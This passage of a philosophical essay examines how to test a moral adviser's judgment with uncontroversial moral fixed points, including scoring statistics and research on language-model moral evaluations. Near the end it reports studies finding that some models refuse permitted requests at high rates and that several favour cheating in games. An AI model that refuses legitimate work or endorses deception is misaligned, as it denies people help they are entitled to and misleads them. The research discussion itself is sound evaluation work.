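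*Why Moral Paradoxes Support Error Theory* (2022) argues that because paradoxes like Parfit's force everyone to accept some very counterintuitive moral claims, error theory is no worse off than its rivals in this respect. *An Erroneous Argument for Error Theory* (2025) rejects that argument. One large difference is that a person can escape a paradox by giving up a single proposition about populations, whereas an error theorist also has to give up the claim that torture is wrong.

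Even if Cowie's main argument succeeded, it would apply most directly to judgments about which outcomes are better. He accepts that someone might call the result an error theory about goodness alone, but he doubts it could be limited to goodness, because Arrhenius has also constructed versions about which acts are wrong. Nobody has derived a contradiction from Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's ten propositions, and their modest wording makes one unlikely, because an act can be pro tanto wrong even if every alternative is too. Cowie's argument concerns rankings of outcomes, and one outcome can't be both worse and not worse than another.

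## Whether the fixed points are varied enough to bear on disputed questions

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's ten examples describe different acts, but they might cover only a narrow range of moral situations, so a tester has to check that range. Ten readings in ice water don't show whether a thermometer is accurate at 165°F. The table sorts the examples by moral concept, the people affected, the agent's motive, and whether there are opposing considerations.

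| Example | Moral concept | People affected | Agent's motive | Do considerations conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recreational killing | Wrong | A fellow person | Recreation | No |
| Breaking a promise | Wrong | Someone relying on it | Convenience | Barely: keeping it is a nuisance |
| Humiliation | Wrong | Other people | Pleasure | No |
| Torture | Wrong | People who inconvenienced the agent | Annoyance | No |
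| Burdens for looks | Wrong | People with a certain appearance | A reaction to their looks | No |
| Mass killing | Wrong | Many innocent people | A mild desire | Barely: a mild desire against many lives |
| Gratitude | Admirable | A benefactor | Unspecified | No |
| Easy aid | Reason | Those in distress | Unspecified | Barely: helping costs very little |
| Costless justice | Should | Unspecified | Unspecified | No: the cost is zero |
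| Others' interests | Moral weight | Other people and the agent | Unspecified | Yes, but when each side wins is unspecified |

In all six examples about wrongness, the agent has a petty or cruel motive. A judge could get them all right by condemning any serious harm or broken promise that comes from a bad motive. That rule wouldn't help with assisted dying, because doctors who help a patient to die usually want to end suffering, and those who refuse usually want to protect life.

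None of the ten examples is a claim that an act is permissible, either. A judge who condemned everything people do would get all six right, so a tester can use these items to detect a judge who is too lenient but not one who is too strict. This matters because many disputed questions, including the hospital's, are about whether an act is permissible. A tester can partly fix the problem by adding harmless acts, such as whistling, that a judge ought to allow.

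### What the ten examples leave out

*The epistemology of moral disagreement* (Cosker-Rowland, 2017) gives some examples of deep moral disagreement: abortion, euthanasia, bombing other countries, strongly redistributive taxation, killing one person to save five, and eating meat for fun. The ten anchors have little bearing on most of these.

The largest gap concerns who counts morally. The anchors protect "others" and "innocent people", and people on both sides of the abortion debate can accept them while disagreeing about whether a foetus is a person. The status of animals is just as open. Replacing people with animals in the anchor about mass killing would turn a claim that hardly anyone denies into one close to what vegetarians and meat-eaters argue about. A tester could add that it is wrong to torture a cat for fun, which is about as evident as the original ten anchors, but most meat-eaters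 would agree, so it would do little to settle that argument.

None of the examples in the list involves a conflict between serious duties. Nor does the list help with trade-offs between numbers of people. The example about mass killing sets many deaths against a mild desire, so it gives no guidance to someone who can save five people only by killing one, or to an ambulance crew choosing between one badly injured person and several with lesser injuries.

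The fixed points also leave out future people. A government choosing where to bury nuclear waste may affect people who won't be born for thousands of years, and some policies affect which people are born at all. A tester can't simply add the most obvious principles about future populations, because Arrhenius showed that five of them conflict.

The list's only claim about justice is that people should act justly when doing so requires no sacrifice. A judge can accept this whatever he thinks justice is. In a survey that Cosker-Rowland cites, tenured political philosophers split exactly 50/50 on whether justice requires equality, and presumably both halves would accept the claim on the list.

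### Inferring wider verdicts from the anchors

A narrow list of fixed points could still be useful if people could infer new verdicts from it. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau leave open how much more knowledge these inferences would produce.

Inference works best when the only missing premise is factual. Suppose a landlord who turns away black applicants says they are more likely to fall behind on the rent. If his own records show that they pay as reliably as anyone else, and he still refuses them, it is hard to deny that he is imposing a burden on people simply because of how they look. If the burden is severe, the anchor applies. Vavova (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism*, points out that some apparently moral disputes are really about facts. Two people may disagree about the death penalty only because they disagree about whether it deters murder, and better evidence could then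 settle the dispute.

More often, the inference needs another moral premise. Peter Singer argued that if you ought to ruin your clothes to save a child drowning in a shallow pond, you ought to give money to save children dying of poverty far away. The anchor about easy aid, which seems to cover the pond, is only that there is *some* moral reason to help. A judge can accept that and still deny that anyone is obliged to give to charity. To reach Singer's conclusion, the judge would also have to accept two disputed premises: that distance makes no moral difference, and that a small donation is still a small cost when the donor has already made a hundred others.

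Judith Jarvis Thomson's argument about abortion has a similar structure. She imagines a man who wakes up in hospital connected to a famous violinist, who will die unless he can use the man's kidneys for nine months. Most people think the man may unplug himself. *Is it reasonable to rely on intuition in ethics* (2015) considers someone who has no clear opinion about this, and observes that Thomson's argument might still persuade that person that *if* the man may unplug himself, a woman may abort a foetus with full moral status. This is progress, because it connects two questions that had seemed separate. But to reach a verdict on abortion, that person also has to decide whether the man may unplug himself, and none of the ten anchors covers that case.

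Conflicts between duties are harder still. Suppose Nadia has promised to drive her neighbour to a job interview. On the way to collect him, she passes a stranger whose car has broken down in freezing rain and whose phone is dead. If she stops to help, her neighbour will miss his interview, but if she doesn't, the stranger faces a long and slightly dangerous walk.

Neither the anchor about promises nor the one about aid strictly applies. Nadia wouldn't be breaking her promise merely for convenience, and helping would take more than a very small sacrifice, because the neighbour would miss his interview. She needs the broader principles that it is always pro tanto wrong to break a promise on which someone is relying, and that there is always some moral reason to help a person in distress.

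Suppose she accepts both principles. Let *P* be the moral weight of keeping this promise and *A* the weight of helping this stranger. The principles imply that *P* > 0 and *A* > 0, but not which is greater. Nadia should drive on if *P* > *A* and stop if *A* > *P*. One judge might think that *P* is 5 and *A* is 3, and another might think the reverse, so they would reach opposite overall verdicts while accepting the same principles.

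People can be sure of some comparisons without a scale for moral weight. *A* would clearly be greater than *P* if the stranger were bleeding to death, and clearly smaller if he only wanted to know the way to a café. These overall verdicts are about as evident as the ten anchors, and they put some limits on how a sensible judge can weigh promises against aid. But the case of the man in the rain falls between those limits, and so, presumably, does the case of a patient who asks to die.

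### The "unconnected heap" objection

A deeper moral principle might supply the missing weights. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau consider the objection that their fixed points are an "unconnected heap of duties". According to this objection, a moral theory needs a coherent structure to explain why acts are right or wrong and to guide people in cases that the listed duties don't cover.

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau reply that they never claimed the fixed points were fundamental. Some may follow from more general fixed points, such as Ross's duties or the principle that it is wrong to harm other rational agents merely for the pleasure of it. All of them might even follow from a single supreme principle, though they think it is too early to say how systematic morality is. They also deny that a supreme principle would stop the fixed points from being conceptual truths. On their definition, a conceptual truth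 holds in virtue of the essences of its concepts, but not necessarily *solely* in virtue of them, so it could also follow from something more general.

This is a good answer to the charge that the fixed points must be an unconnected heap, but it helps a tester only if somebody knows the deeper principle. The principle about harming rational agents for pleasure unifies a few of the examples, but it doesn't settle what Nadia should do or how anyone should treat animals or foetuses, which aren't rational agents. A supreme principle might settle all these questions, but if the hospital knew it and could apply it, the hospital could work out the answer about assisted dying for itself.

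A tester also can't easily find the principle by looking for one that fits the ten examples, because very different principles can fit them all. For example, principles that all rule out recreational slaughter can differ on whether it is right to kill one person to save five. Similarly, many curves can pass through the same ten points on a graph, and the points narrow the choice even less when they are bunched together at one end.

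### Four judges with nearly the same score

If the anchors don't entail enough to settle disputed questions, a tester can still treat correct answers as evidence of general moral competence. An adviser who has shown good judgment about humiliation and torture may also have good judgment about assisted dying. Employers use typing tests in the same way, as evidence of how well an applicant will type other passages at work.

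We can examine this suggestion by imagining four thoughtful judges with different moral outlooks. The first is an act utilitarian, who judges each act only by its effects on well-being. The second is a Kantian, who thinks we must never treat anyone merely as a means. The third is a pluralist like Ross, who recognises several basic duties and weighs them case by case. The fourth is a religious traditionalist, who relies on scripture and the teaching of his church.

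The utilitarian has the most trouble with the list. She agrees that humiliating people for pleasure is pro tanto wrong, because their distress counts against it, but she also has to count the humiliator's pleasure in its favour. Promises are harder for her. If a man breaks a promise to meet his friend at the station, she can usually object that the friend has lost an afternoon. But if the friend was relying on him and enjoyed the wait, she can find nothing in the broken promise itself that counts against what the man did. She could say that breaking such promises usually does harm, which is close to the anchor but weaker.

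A strict Kantian may object to the words "pro tanto", because Kant thought that some duties have no exceptions. He may say that torturing someone for being annoying is simply wrong and that nothing could outweigh it. He may also object to comparing whose interests are "weightier", since he thinks about what people owe one another and doesn't add up interests. But he condemns all the acts on the list, so a sensible tester would give him full marks.

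The pluralist passes easily, partly because the list is written in his vocabulary of pro tanto duties, an idea Ross did more than anyone to popularise. The pluralist's comfort with the wording shows that he holds a certain theory, but it is no evidence that he judges real cases better than the Kantian does.

The traditionalist may think that acts are wrong because God forbids them, and so deny that the anchors are conceptual truths, but he can still affirm all ten. God's command that Abraham sacrifice his son doesn't conflict with the anchor about acts done for recreation, because that wasn't Abraham's reason for acting.

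So three of the judges score ten, and the utilitarian scores nine or ten, depending on how strictly the tester marks her answer about promises. The judges could easily answer three disputed questions as follows.

| Judge | Early abortion | Eating meat from factory farms | Aid to the distant poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarian | Permissible, because the foetus can't yet suffer and the woman may suffer a lot | Wrong, because the animals lose far more than diners gain | People must give until giving more would do as much harm as good |
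| Kantian | Permissible, because an early foetus isn't a rational agent | Permissible, though people shouldn't be cruel | People must help sometimes, but may choose when and how much |
| Pluralist | Permissible, because the woman's claims outweigh a weaker duty to the foetus | Wrong when other food is available | People must give a fair amount, after meeting duties to family and others |
| Religious traditionalist | Wrong, because human life is sacred from conception | Permissible, because God gave people the use of animals | People must give a fixed share of their income, and more if they can |

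These verdicts belong to four imaginary people, whose theories don't strictly require them. A utilitarian might oppose abortion because it prevents a happy life. Christine Korsgaard, a prominent Kantian, argues that people should treat animals as ends in themselves. But if judges who share a theory can also disagree, a judge's verdicts are even harder to predict from the anchors.

No two judges agree on all three questions, so at most one of them can be entirely right. We can't tell from the anchors which one, if any, that is. If a strict tester marks the utilitarian down over promises, we learn something about her theory, but it would be odd to treat the lower mark as evidence against her view of factory farming, which the pluralist shares.

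Real philosophers are about as divided. In the survey that Cosker-Rowland cites, 35 per cent of tenured moral philosophers favoured deontology (which includes Kant's and Ross's views), 23 per cent consequentialism (which includes utilitarianism), 12 per cent virtue ethics, and 30 per cent something else.

### Elga on allied questions

The hospital might try to narrow the field by asking candidates about questions closer to assisted dying. An argument in Adam Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) suggests why this is difficult. Elga defends the *equal weight view* of how to respond to disagreement. Roughly, if you thought beforehand that a friend was as likely as you to be right if the two of you disagreed, then when you do disagree, you should think each of you equally likely to be right.

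He argues for this by imagining that you and a friend watch a long series of horse races and sometimes disagree about which horse won. If you were entitled to be 70 per cent confident that you were right in each disagreement, then after many disagreements you could conclude that you were the better judge without ever having checked a result, which would be as absurd as Roxanne's test of her fuel gauge.

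Elga thinks the equal weight view doesn't require people to give up nearly all their controversial opinions, even though they know intelligent and well-informed people who disagree with them, because moral disputes come in clusters. In his example, Ann and Beth are friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about abortion. They have also discussed whether human beings have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and how important rights are in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these questions. So even if Ann sets aside her own reasoning about abortion, she doesn't expect Beth to be as reliable as she is on that subject.

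Beth could object that Ann is assuming her own answers to the other questions are right too. Perhaps Ann should set aside the whole cluster before comparing the two of them. Elga replies that if Ann sets aside so much of her moral outlook, she no longer has a definite opinion about how reliable Beth is. Ann may know that Beth is good at mathematics and a perceptive film critic, but she would have to decide whether those abilities make someone better at ethics, and her view about that depends on the moral opinions she has set aside. By contrast, if two friends disagree about a long multiplication, each can check the other's record on other sums.

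Björkholm (2025), in *Deep moral disagreements and defective contexts*, similarly describes how people who try to resolve deep disagreements only uncover further ones that come from their underlying commitments. Björkholm's examples include abortion and whether people have a moral obligation to get vaccinated.

Elga accepts that people will usually defer most to advisers who already agree with them on closely linked questions. He adds that people should still listen to opposing arguments with an open mind, and that someone who disagrees with them about only a few questions may deserve a lot of weight. But a hospital that chose an adviser this way would tend to appoint one who shared its outlook. If its staff tested candidates on the sanctity of life and the importance of choice, and graded the answers by their own opinions, the adviser they chose would probably confirm what they already thought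 about assisted dying.

The moral fixed points seem to provide the neutral ground that Ann and Beth lack. Cosker-Rowland replies to Elga that people who disagree about abortion still agree that slavery is wrong, and that it is wrong to torture and kill innocent people for fun. People also have friends they trust who disagree with them about animals but share nearly all their other moral views. Cosker-Rowland thinks this agreement is enough for people to treat many of their opponents as roughly their equals.

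The second example is more convincing than the first. A friend who agrees with you about war, taxes, family duties and medical ethics has, in your view, judged well on many questions that other people get wrong, while a stranger who condemns torture for fun has only got right what nearly everyone gets right. Elga could also repeat his point about film criticism, since Ann and Beth may disagree about how well a person's verdicts on torture predict their verdict on abortion.

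An example from Vavova shows that such minimal agreement is weak evidence of reliability. Suppose you think an ice jam has caused a leak in your office ceiling, and someone disagrees. All you know about this person is that they are human. They could be a Californian who has never seen snow, or someone from Wisconsin who knows far more about ice than you do. Vavova says you can't judge which of you is more reliable. Learning that the person knows ice is cold would hardly help, and learning that a moral adviser opposes torture seems about as informative.

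Vavova also compares three people who disagree with you about abortion. One agrees with you about every other moral question, one is a political opponent who disagrees with you about many of them, and one is a homicidal sociopath who disagrees with you about all of them. The more moral beliefs you share with someone, the better you can judge how reliable they are. The hospital can use the anchors to check that its adviser isn't like the sociopath, but not to find out whether the adviser is more like the first person or the second. Even if it could, it would be measuring how much the adviser agrees with it.

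### Harder anchors

A tester can make a better test by combining anchors. Suppose a benefactor who made great sacrifices for you asks you to repay him by joining in when he humiliates a waiter for fun. Gratitude is a reason to do what he asks, but almost everyone will agree that you should refuse. Or suppose you have promised to meet a friend for coffee, and on the way you can pull a toddler out of a pond, but doing so would make you ten minutes late. You should obviously stop. Judges who had only memorised a list of duties might get these cases wrong, because the cases require weighing one duty against another.

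The tester can then make the cases gradually harder, for example by replacing the toddler with Nadia's stranded motorist, and then with a tourist who wants directions. As the two sides become more evenly balanced, judges will disagree more, but the tester will also be less sure of the right answer.

Moderately settled questions involve the same trade-off. In 1850, whether slavery is wrong would have been an excellent test question because it would have divided the judges, but many testers would have had the wrong answer. Killoren argues that many of slavery's defenders had the same facts as its opponents and held logically consistent views. Sherman replies that false beliefs about race and black people's abilities were widespread, and that people now have information that most of slavery's defenders lacked. Testers can therefore be much more confident of the answer today, but so can nearly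 everyone they might test.

Another candidate is a surgeon who could save five patients by secretly killing a healthy visitor and transplanting his organs. Most people are confident that this would be wrong. The case would also separate the four judges, since a strict act utilitarian has to approve of the killing if it would produce the most well-being. But some careful philosophers accept that conclusion, and a tester who marks them down is taking a side on a question that is still disputed. The risk of an error in the answer key also grows with the number of items. If a tester were 90 per cent sure of each of ten answers, and the chances of error were independent, there would be about a 65 per cent chance that at least one was wrong.

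The best items for the hospital would be judgments that thoughtful people on both sides of the dispute accept but some candidates get wrong. Many supporters and opponents of assisted dying agree that a competent adult may refuse a life-saving blood transfusion, and that doctors may treat severe pain with drugs that might shorten a dying patient's life. They also mostly agree that a doctor shouldn't help a healthy nineteen-year-old die because his girlfriend has left him. A candidate who thought doctors should force the transfusion on the patient would be too strict, and one who would help the nineteen-year-old die would be too lenient.

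These items are less certain than the wrongness of recreational slaughter, but they are much closer to the hospital's question and don't favour either side. They would help the hospital reject careless candidates from both camps, while the best supporter and the best opponent of assisted dying would both pass.

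## Scoring a judge and reading the result

After the hospital chooses its anchors, it has to put them to the adviser, score the answers and decide what the score means. Even with a perfect answer key, it could make the mistake of counting near-copies of one question as separate items, or of treating a high score as evidence about how the adviser would answer questions it was never asked.

### Setting up the test

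The tester should write down the correct answer to every item before anyone takes the test. Ideally, two people would do this separately and drop any item on which they disagree. They also need to decide beforehand how to mark awkward answers. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau would accept "cruel" in place of "wrong", for example, and an error theorist's answers might count if she gives them on the supposition that some things are wrong. If the hospital decides only after reading the answers, it may favor the candidate it already likes.

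Each anchor needs several versions in different words and settings, since a judge might object to humiliation in an office but not in a barracks. The test also needs items whose correct answer is "permissible". If these make up half the test, a judge who condemns everything or allows everything will get half the items wrong. The most useful permissible items differ from a wrongful act by one relevant fact.

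| Anchor | Wrong | Permissible |
|---|---|---|
| Humiliation | A manager makes fun of a trainee's stammer to amuse the team | A manager makes fun of her own stammer to amuse the team |
| Promises | A man leaves his friend waiting at the station because he is comfortable on the sofa | The man stays on the sofa after his friend phones to cancel |
| Killing | A hunter shoots a stranger for sport | A hunter shoots at a paper target for sport |
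| Burdens for looks | A landlord turns away a tenant because of her skin colour | A landlord turns away a tenant because the flat is already let |

A judge who reacts only to the mention of a stammer or a gun will do badly on these pairs. The tester should also change details that don't matter, such as people's names, and check that the verdict stays the same. Counting errors of strictness and leniency separately helps, because on assisted dying they would push the adviser in opposite directions.

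The tester also has to set the pass mark in advance. Good judges misread questions even when every answer is obvious, and an item or two may be faulty, so there is reason to accept less than a perfect score. A lower mark also suits the cluster view, on which a competent judge may reject a few fixed points. The next table shows how two pass marks would work on a test of 60 items, assuming that one error doesn't make another more likely.

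| Judge's true error rate | Chance of no errors | Chance of three errors or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 30% | 97% |
| 10% | 0.2% | 14% |
| 20% | Almost zero | 0.1% |

A hospital that required all 60 answers to be right would turn away most of the judges who are wrong only 2 per cent of the time. Allowing three errors lets nearly all of them through and still stops most of the bad judges. The hospital could let certain wrong answers disqualify a judge on their own, since it probably shouldn't appoint someone who sincerely approves of recreational killing, even if the other 59 answers are right.

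Testing many candidates makes a lenient pass mark riskier. If the hospital tested twenty people who each got 10 per cent of such questions wrong, there would be about a 95 per cent chance that at least one of them passed. People who compare language models have the same problem. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that deals with it by correcting for every comparison between models, including those a researcher might not report.

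Finally, the tester should ask candidates to explain each miss. A candidate may have thought the trainee was in on the joke, in which case the tester can ask again with clearer wording. A utilitarian may have answered from her theory of promises, and another candidate may not care about trainees. The tester should decide beforehand which reasons excuse a miss, and preferably leave the marking to someone who doesn't know whose answers they are reading.

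### What a perfect score rules out

Suppose an adviser answers all *n* questions correctly. If her true error rate on such questions is *p*, and her errors are independent, her chance of making no errors is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 per cent upper limit on her error rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance exactly 5 per cent, which is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Items, all correct | Upper limit | Quick estimate, 3/*n* |
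|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

So an adviser who gets ten out of ten could still be wrong about a quarter of the time. The quick estimate is called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise assume that an operation is safe because it has not yet harmed any of their patients. It credits the rule to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley, "If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?"

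Other methods can give different answers for the same score. The usual textbook formula for the margin of error depends on *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, with the observed error rate in place of *p*. After a perfect score this is zero, so the formula implies that the adviser's true error rate is exactly zero, even after only ten questions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using this and other methods based on the central limit theorem when a test of a language model has fewer than a few hundred questions. Some software gives an upper limit of 31 per cent for a perfect score on ten questions, instead of 26. GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains that an ordinary 95 per cent interval leaves a 2.5 per cent chance of error at each end. Because an error rate can't be below zero, only the upper end matters here, and the interval gives 97.5 per cent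 confidence.

The upper limit of 26 per cent means that a judge with that error rate would get a perfect score on ten questions only about one time in twenty. It doesn't mean that there is a 95 per cent chance that this adviser's error rate is below 26 per cent, because that chance also depends on how common error rates that high are among the people who apply.

More importantly, the limit covers only questions like those the tester sampled. A surgeon who has lost no patients in 300 tonsil operations can be fairly confident that the death rate for similar patients is below 1 per cent, but has learned almost nothing about the death rate in heart surgery. An adviser with 300 correct answers about cruelty and broken promises might still be wrong about half of all disputed questions, which the tester didn't sample and couldn't have marked.

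Strictly speaking, even the claim about similar questions requires a random sample, but Cuneo and Shafer-Landau chose their ten examples for being especially clear. A tester could write several hundred items and draw 60 at random. The limit would then apply to the whole collection, though still not to assisted dying.

### Items that resemble each other

The table also assumes that errors are independent, which is unlikely if many items are about the same thing. Someone who sees nothing wrong with mocking a trainee will probably see nothing wrong with mocking a waiter. Let *r* be the correlation between errors on any two items. It is 0 if an error on one item makes an error on another no more likely, and 1 if a judge who gets one item wrong gets them all wrong. A standard correction from survey statistics says that *n* items are worth about

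*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. With *r* = 0.1, 300 items are worth 300/30.9, or about 10. The upper limit after a perfect score then rises from 1 per cent to about 27 per cent. Writing more items of the same kind barely helps, because the formula never gives more than 1/*r*, which is 10 in this case. Even if *r* is only 0.01, the 300 items are worth about 75.

Items usually come in families, and items in the same family resemble each other much more than items in different families. Suppose the tester writes 30 families of ten items, with a correlation of 0.5 within each family and none between families. Each family then provides as much information as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent items, so all 300 items provide as much as about 55. A tester with time to write more items should therefore test a new kind of wrong rather than add an eleventh item about humiliating someone.

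Researchers who treat repeated answers to the same question as independent underestimate their margin of error, as *evalci* notes, citing Miller (2024). Repeating a question does show whether a judge is consistent, but the tester should count the question only once.

The tester can't estimate *r* from a perfect score, because there are no errors to compare. The estimate has to come from other judges who made mistakes, and there may be few mistakes on very easy items. It therefore makes sense to try several values of *r* and see how much the limit changes. Even with the right *r*, substituting the corrected number into the formula for the limit gives only an approximation.

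### How much a pass should change the hospital's mind

The hospital usually knows something about its candidates before they take the test. Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that such knowledge is especially valuable when a test has produced no errors. Statisticians sometimes start from a neutral assumption instead, but different neutral assumptions can lead to conflicting conclusions. After ten correct answers, the expected error rate is 1 in 12 if all error rates were considered equally likely beforehand, and 1 in 22 under another common starting point, the Jeffreys prior. Winkler, Smith and Fryback also warn that deliberately cautious estimates can lead to bad decisions, and they think it is better to be open about what one already believes.

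Suppose there are three kinds of candidate. *Sound* judges handle both easy and disputed questions well. *Unreliable* judges know that torture for fun is wrong and talk sensibly about ethics, but they handle hard cases badly. *Defective* judges see nothing wrong with some kinds of gratuitous cruelty. Using invented figures, suppose the hospital thinks 40 per cent of candidates are sound, 40 per cent are unreliable and 20 per cent are defective. It expects 99 per cent of sound judges to pass, 95 per cent of unreliable ones and 5 per cent of defective ones.

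To apply Bayes' theorem, the hospital multiplies each starting probability by the matching chance of a pass. This gives 0.396 for sound, 0.380 for unreliable and 0.010 for defective, which add up to 0.786. Dividing each product by that total gives the probabilities after a pass. The table also shows what happens if the hospital changes one of its assumptions.

| Kind of judge | Before the test | After a pass | After a pass, if only 50% of unreliable judges pass | After a pass, if 90% of defective judges pass |
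|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Unreliable | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Defective | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.19 |

With the original figures, the test detects defective judges very well. Passing lowers the chance that a candidate is defective from 20 per cent to about 1 per cent, and failing raises it to about 89 per cent. But the test barely separates sound judges from unreliable ones, because both nearly always pass. It also cannot separate judges who hold rival moral theories, since they can all pass too.

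If the unreliable judges' chance of passing falls to 50 per cent, a candidate who passes is about twice as likely to be sound as unreliable. Items that thoughtful people agree on but careless people get wrong, such as those about blood transfusions and the heartbroken nineteen-year-old, might lower the chance that far. Adding more easy items is a poor substitute, because the hospital would need about seventeen independent tests of the original kind to separate the two groups as well as one test that half of the unreliable judges fail.

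The last column is more worrying. Fixed points are unusually easy to fake because everyone knows the expected answers. Even a candidate who enjoys humiliating people knows what a hospital wants to hear about it. If 90 per cent of defective candidates can fake the answers, passing the test is almost no evidence that a candidate isn't defective. The hospital would then learn more from watching how the candidate treats the receptionist.

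A hospital that has already checked references and held interviews may have no defective candidates left. If it initially thinks a candidate is equally likely to be sound or unreliable, a pass on the original test raises the probability that she is sound from 50 to 51 per cent.

The hospital ultimately wants to know whether the adviser is right about assisted dying. Suppose that sound judges are right about disputed questions 80 per cent of the time, unreliable ones 50 per cent and defective ones 30 per cent. Before the test, the adviser's verdict has a 58 per cent chance of being right. A pass on the original test raises this to 65 per cent, and a pass on the harder version to 69 per cent. These percentages are only illustrative, because nobody can measure the three success rates, but they show how a test can be excellent at detecting defective judges and still add only a little to the credibility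 of a particular verdict.

### MoralChoice and the first tests of language models

Many people now ask chatbots for moral advice, and researchers have run tests of this sort on the language models behind them. An early example is MoralChoice, a survey introduced in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023). It has 687 *low-ambiguity* scenarios, in which one action is clearly better. In one of them, a driver can wait for a pedestrian or accelerate and hit them. It also has 680 *high-ambiguity* scenarios, in which neither action is clearly better, such as one where a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child to help her die.

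The scenarios drew on Gert's ten rules. OpenAI's GPT-4 generated 1,142 candidates for the low-ambiguity set, and the researchers removed duplicates and incoherent ones. Three human annotators then judged whether one action was clearly preferable, and the majority decided each case. For the high-ambiguity set, the researchers wrote 100 scenarios by hand, used an older OpenAI model to generate 2,000 more in the same style, and kept 680.

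The researchers gave the survey to 28 models from seven companies. Each question came in six forms, combining three ways of asking with two orders for the options, and they collected several answers to each form. On the low-ambiguity scenarios, most models gave a high probability to the action that the annotators preferred. Six of the smallest models were much less certain. Three of them, from OpenAI, tended to give confident answers that changed with the wording or the order of the options, while small models from Google and BigScience were uncertain on every form.

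On the high-ambiguity scenarios, most models divided their answers between the two actions. Seven models usually favoured one action, by about 80 to 20 on average. Four of these, including GPT-4 and an early version of Anthropic's Claude, agreed closely with one another and strongly favoured refusing to help the dying mother. Scherrer and colleagues suspect that these models agree because their makers trained them on human preferences in similar ways. If so, their agreement gives a hospital little more evidence against assisted dying than one model's answer would.

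The researchers noticed that errors on easy questions often involved cheating or deception in sports and games. At least seven of the 28 models strongly favoured pretending to be fouled in basketball, dealing oneself better cards from the bottom of the deck, or taking a shortcut in a marathon. A tester who recorded only the total score would have missed this pattern.

As a test of a moral judge, MoralChoice has some weaknesses. A majority vote of three lets an item through when one annotator disagrees, which is too lenient for a proposition that nobody is supposed to be able to deny. GPT-4 also helped to write the easy questions and then answered them. Humans decided the answers, so this isn't as bad as Roxanne's fuel gauge, but the survey may have lacked the kinds of question that GPT-4 was worst at generating. And since every easy scenario contained a good option and a bad one, the survey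 couldn't detect a model that would have condemned both.

MoralChoice also shows how much the method of counting matters. The researchers collected five answers to each of six forms of every low-ambiguity scenario, or 20,610 answers per model. If a model got them all right, counting each answer separately would give an upper limit on its error rate of about 0.015 per cent. Counting each scenario once would give about 0.4 per cent, and the true limit would be higher still if scenarios that involve the same rule resemble one another.

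The survey's easy, low-ambiguity scenarios soon stopped distinguishing between models. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) reports that many newer models did almost perfectly on them. On the high-ambiguity scenarios, changing the type of question made the models' answers much less consistent. Later researchers have therefore looked for other things to measure.

### Irrelevant changes and excessive refusals

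One test is whether a judge still answers correctly after changes that shouldn't matter. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (2025) examined dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare, and found that very subtle changes to the labels in a question could change researchers' conclusions about a model's moral preferences. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) added emotional but irrelevant material to MoralChoice scenarios. Zhu and Lazar (2026) report in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that this shifted some judgments by more than 30 per cent, even in low-ambiguity cases. The effects varied by model. One small Llama model became less likely to choose the moral action in both sets of scenarios, and unpleasant distractors tended to affect it most.

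Other evidence is more favourable. In *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025), human judges compared moral analyses by people and by language models without knowing which was which. They rated the models at least as highly on ordinary short cases, but several models did worse than people when the researchers buried the relevant facts in other detail. The philosopher Seth Lazar, who worked on the study, admits that its twelve cases were too few. His *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* describes a newer experiment with 1,000 cases, to which his laboratory added irrelevant detail, chat transcripts and the distractors from Shaw's study. Even with these additions, newer models picked out largely the same morally relevant facts.

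The two sets of results are compatible, because a model could list the right facts and still let a sad anecdote influence its verdict. It is safer for a tester to check both, since a model that gives the right answer about the trainee's stammer only when nobody mentions a recent funeral hasn't really got the item right.

The case for including permissible items is even stronger with language models, since their makers train them to refuse harmful requests. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, asked 18 model configurations for help getting round rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority, or that allowed a justified exception. The models refused 75.4 per cent of the time, even when helping posed no separate safety risk. They engaged with the reason the rule didn't deserve obedience in 57.5 per cent of cases, but this had little effect on whether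 they helped.

The researchers also included requests that a model ought to refuse. Lazar reports that OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate whether or not refusal was justified, while xAI's Grok seldom refused either kind of request. Claude and Google's Gemini were better at telling the two kinds apart, though they also refused too often. The GPT models would have scored very well on a test with only harmful requests, and Grok would have scored best on one with only harmless requests.

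Refusing to help isn't quite the same as judging an act wrong. A cautious pharmacist, for example, might refuse a sale without disapproving of the customer. Lazar distinguishes between knowing which actions the reasons support and being disposed to act on those reasons. A hospital that wants only a verdict from a model needs it to have the knowledge, but if the hospital let the model answer patients' messages, it would need both.

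### Marking the reasoning on disputed cases

On disputed questions, a tester might mark the reasoning instead of the verdict. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed existing tests of language models in *Beyond Verdicts* and thought they put too much weight on verdicts and supposedly correct answers. Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) built an ambitious alternative, *MoReBench*, from 1,000 moral dilemmas. These range from whether to eat a friend's unappetising dinner to whether an AI research agent should bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Fifty-three people with expertise in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for judging reasoning about these cases. Each criterion has a weight between −3 and +3, so a response gains marks for noticing an important consideration and loses them for dangerous advice.

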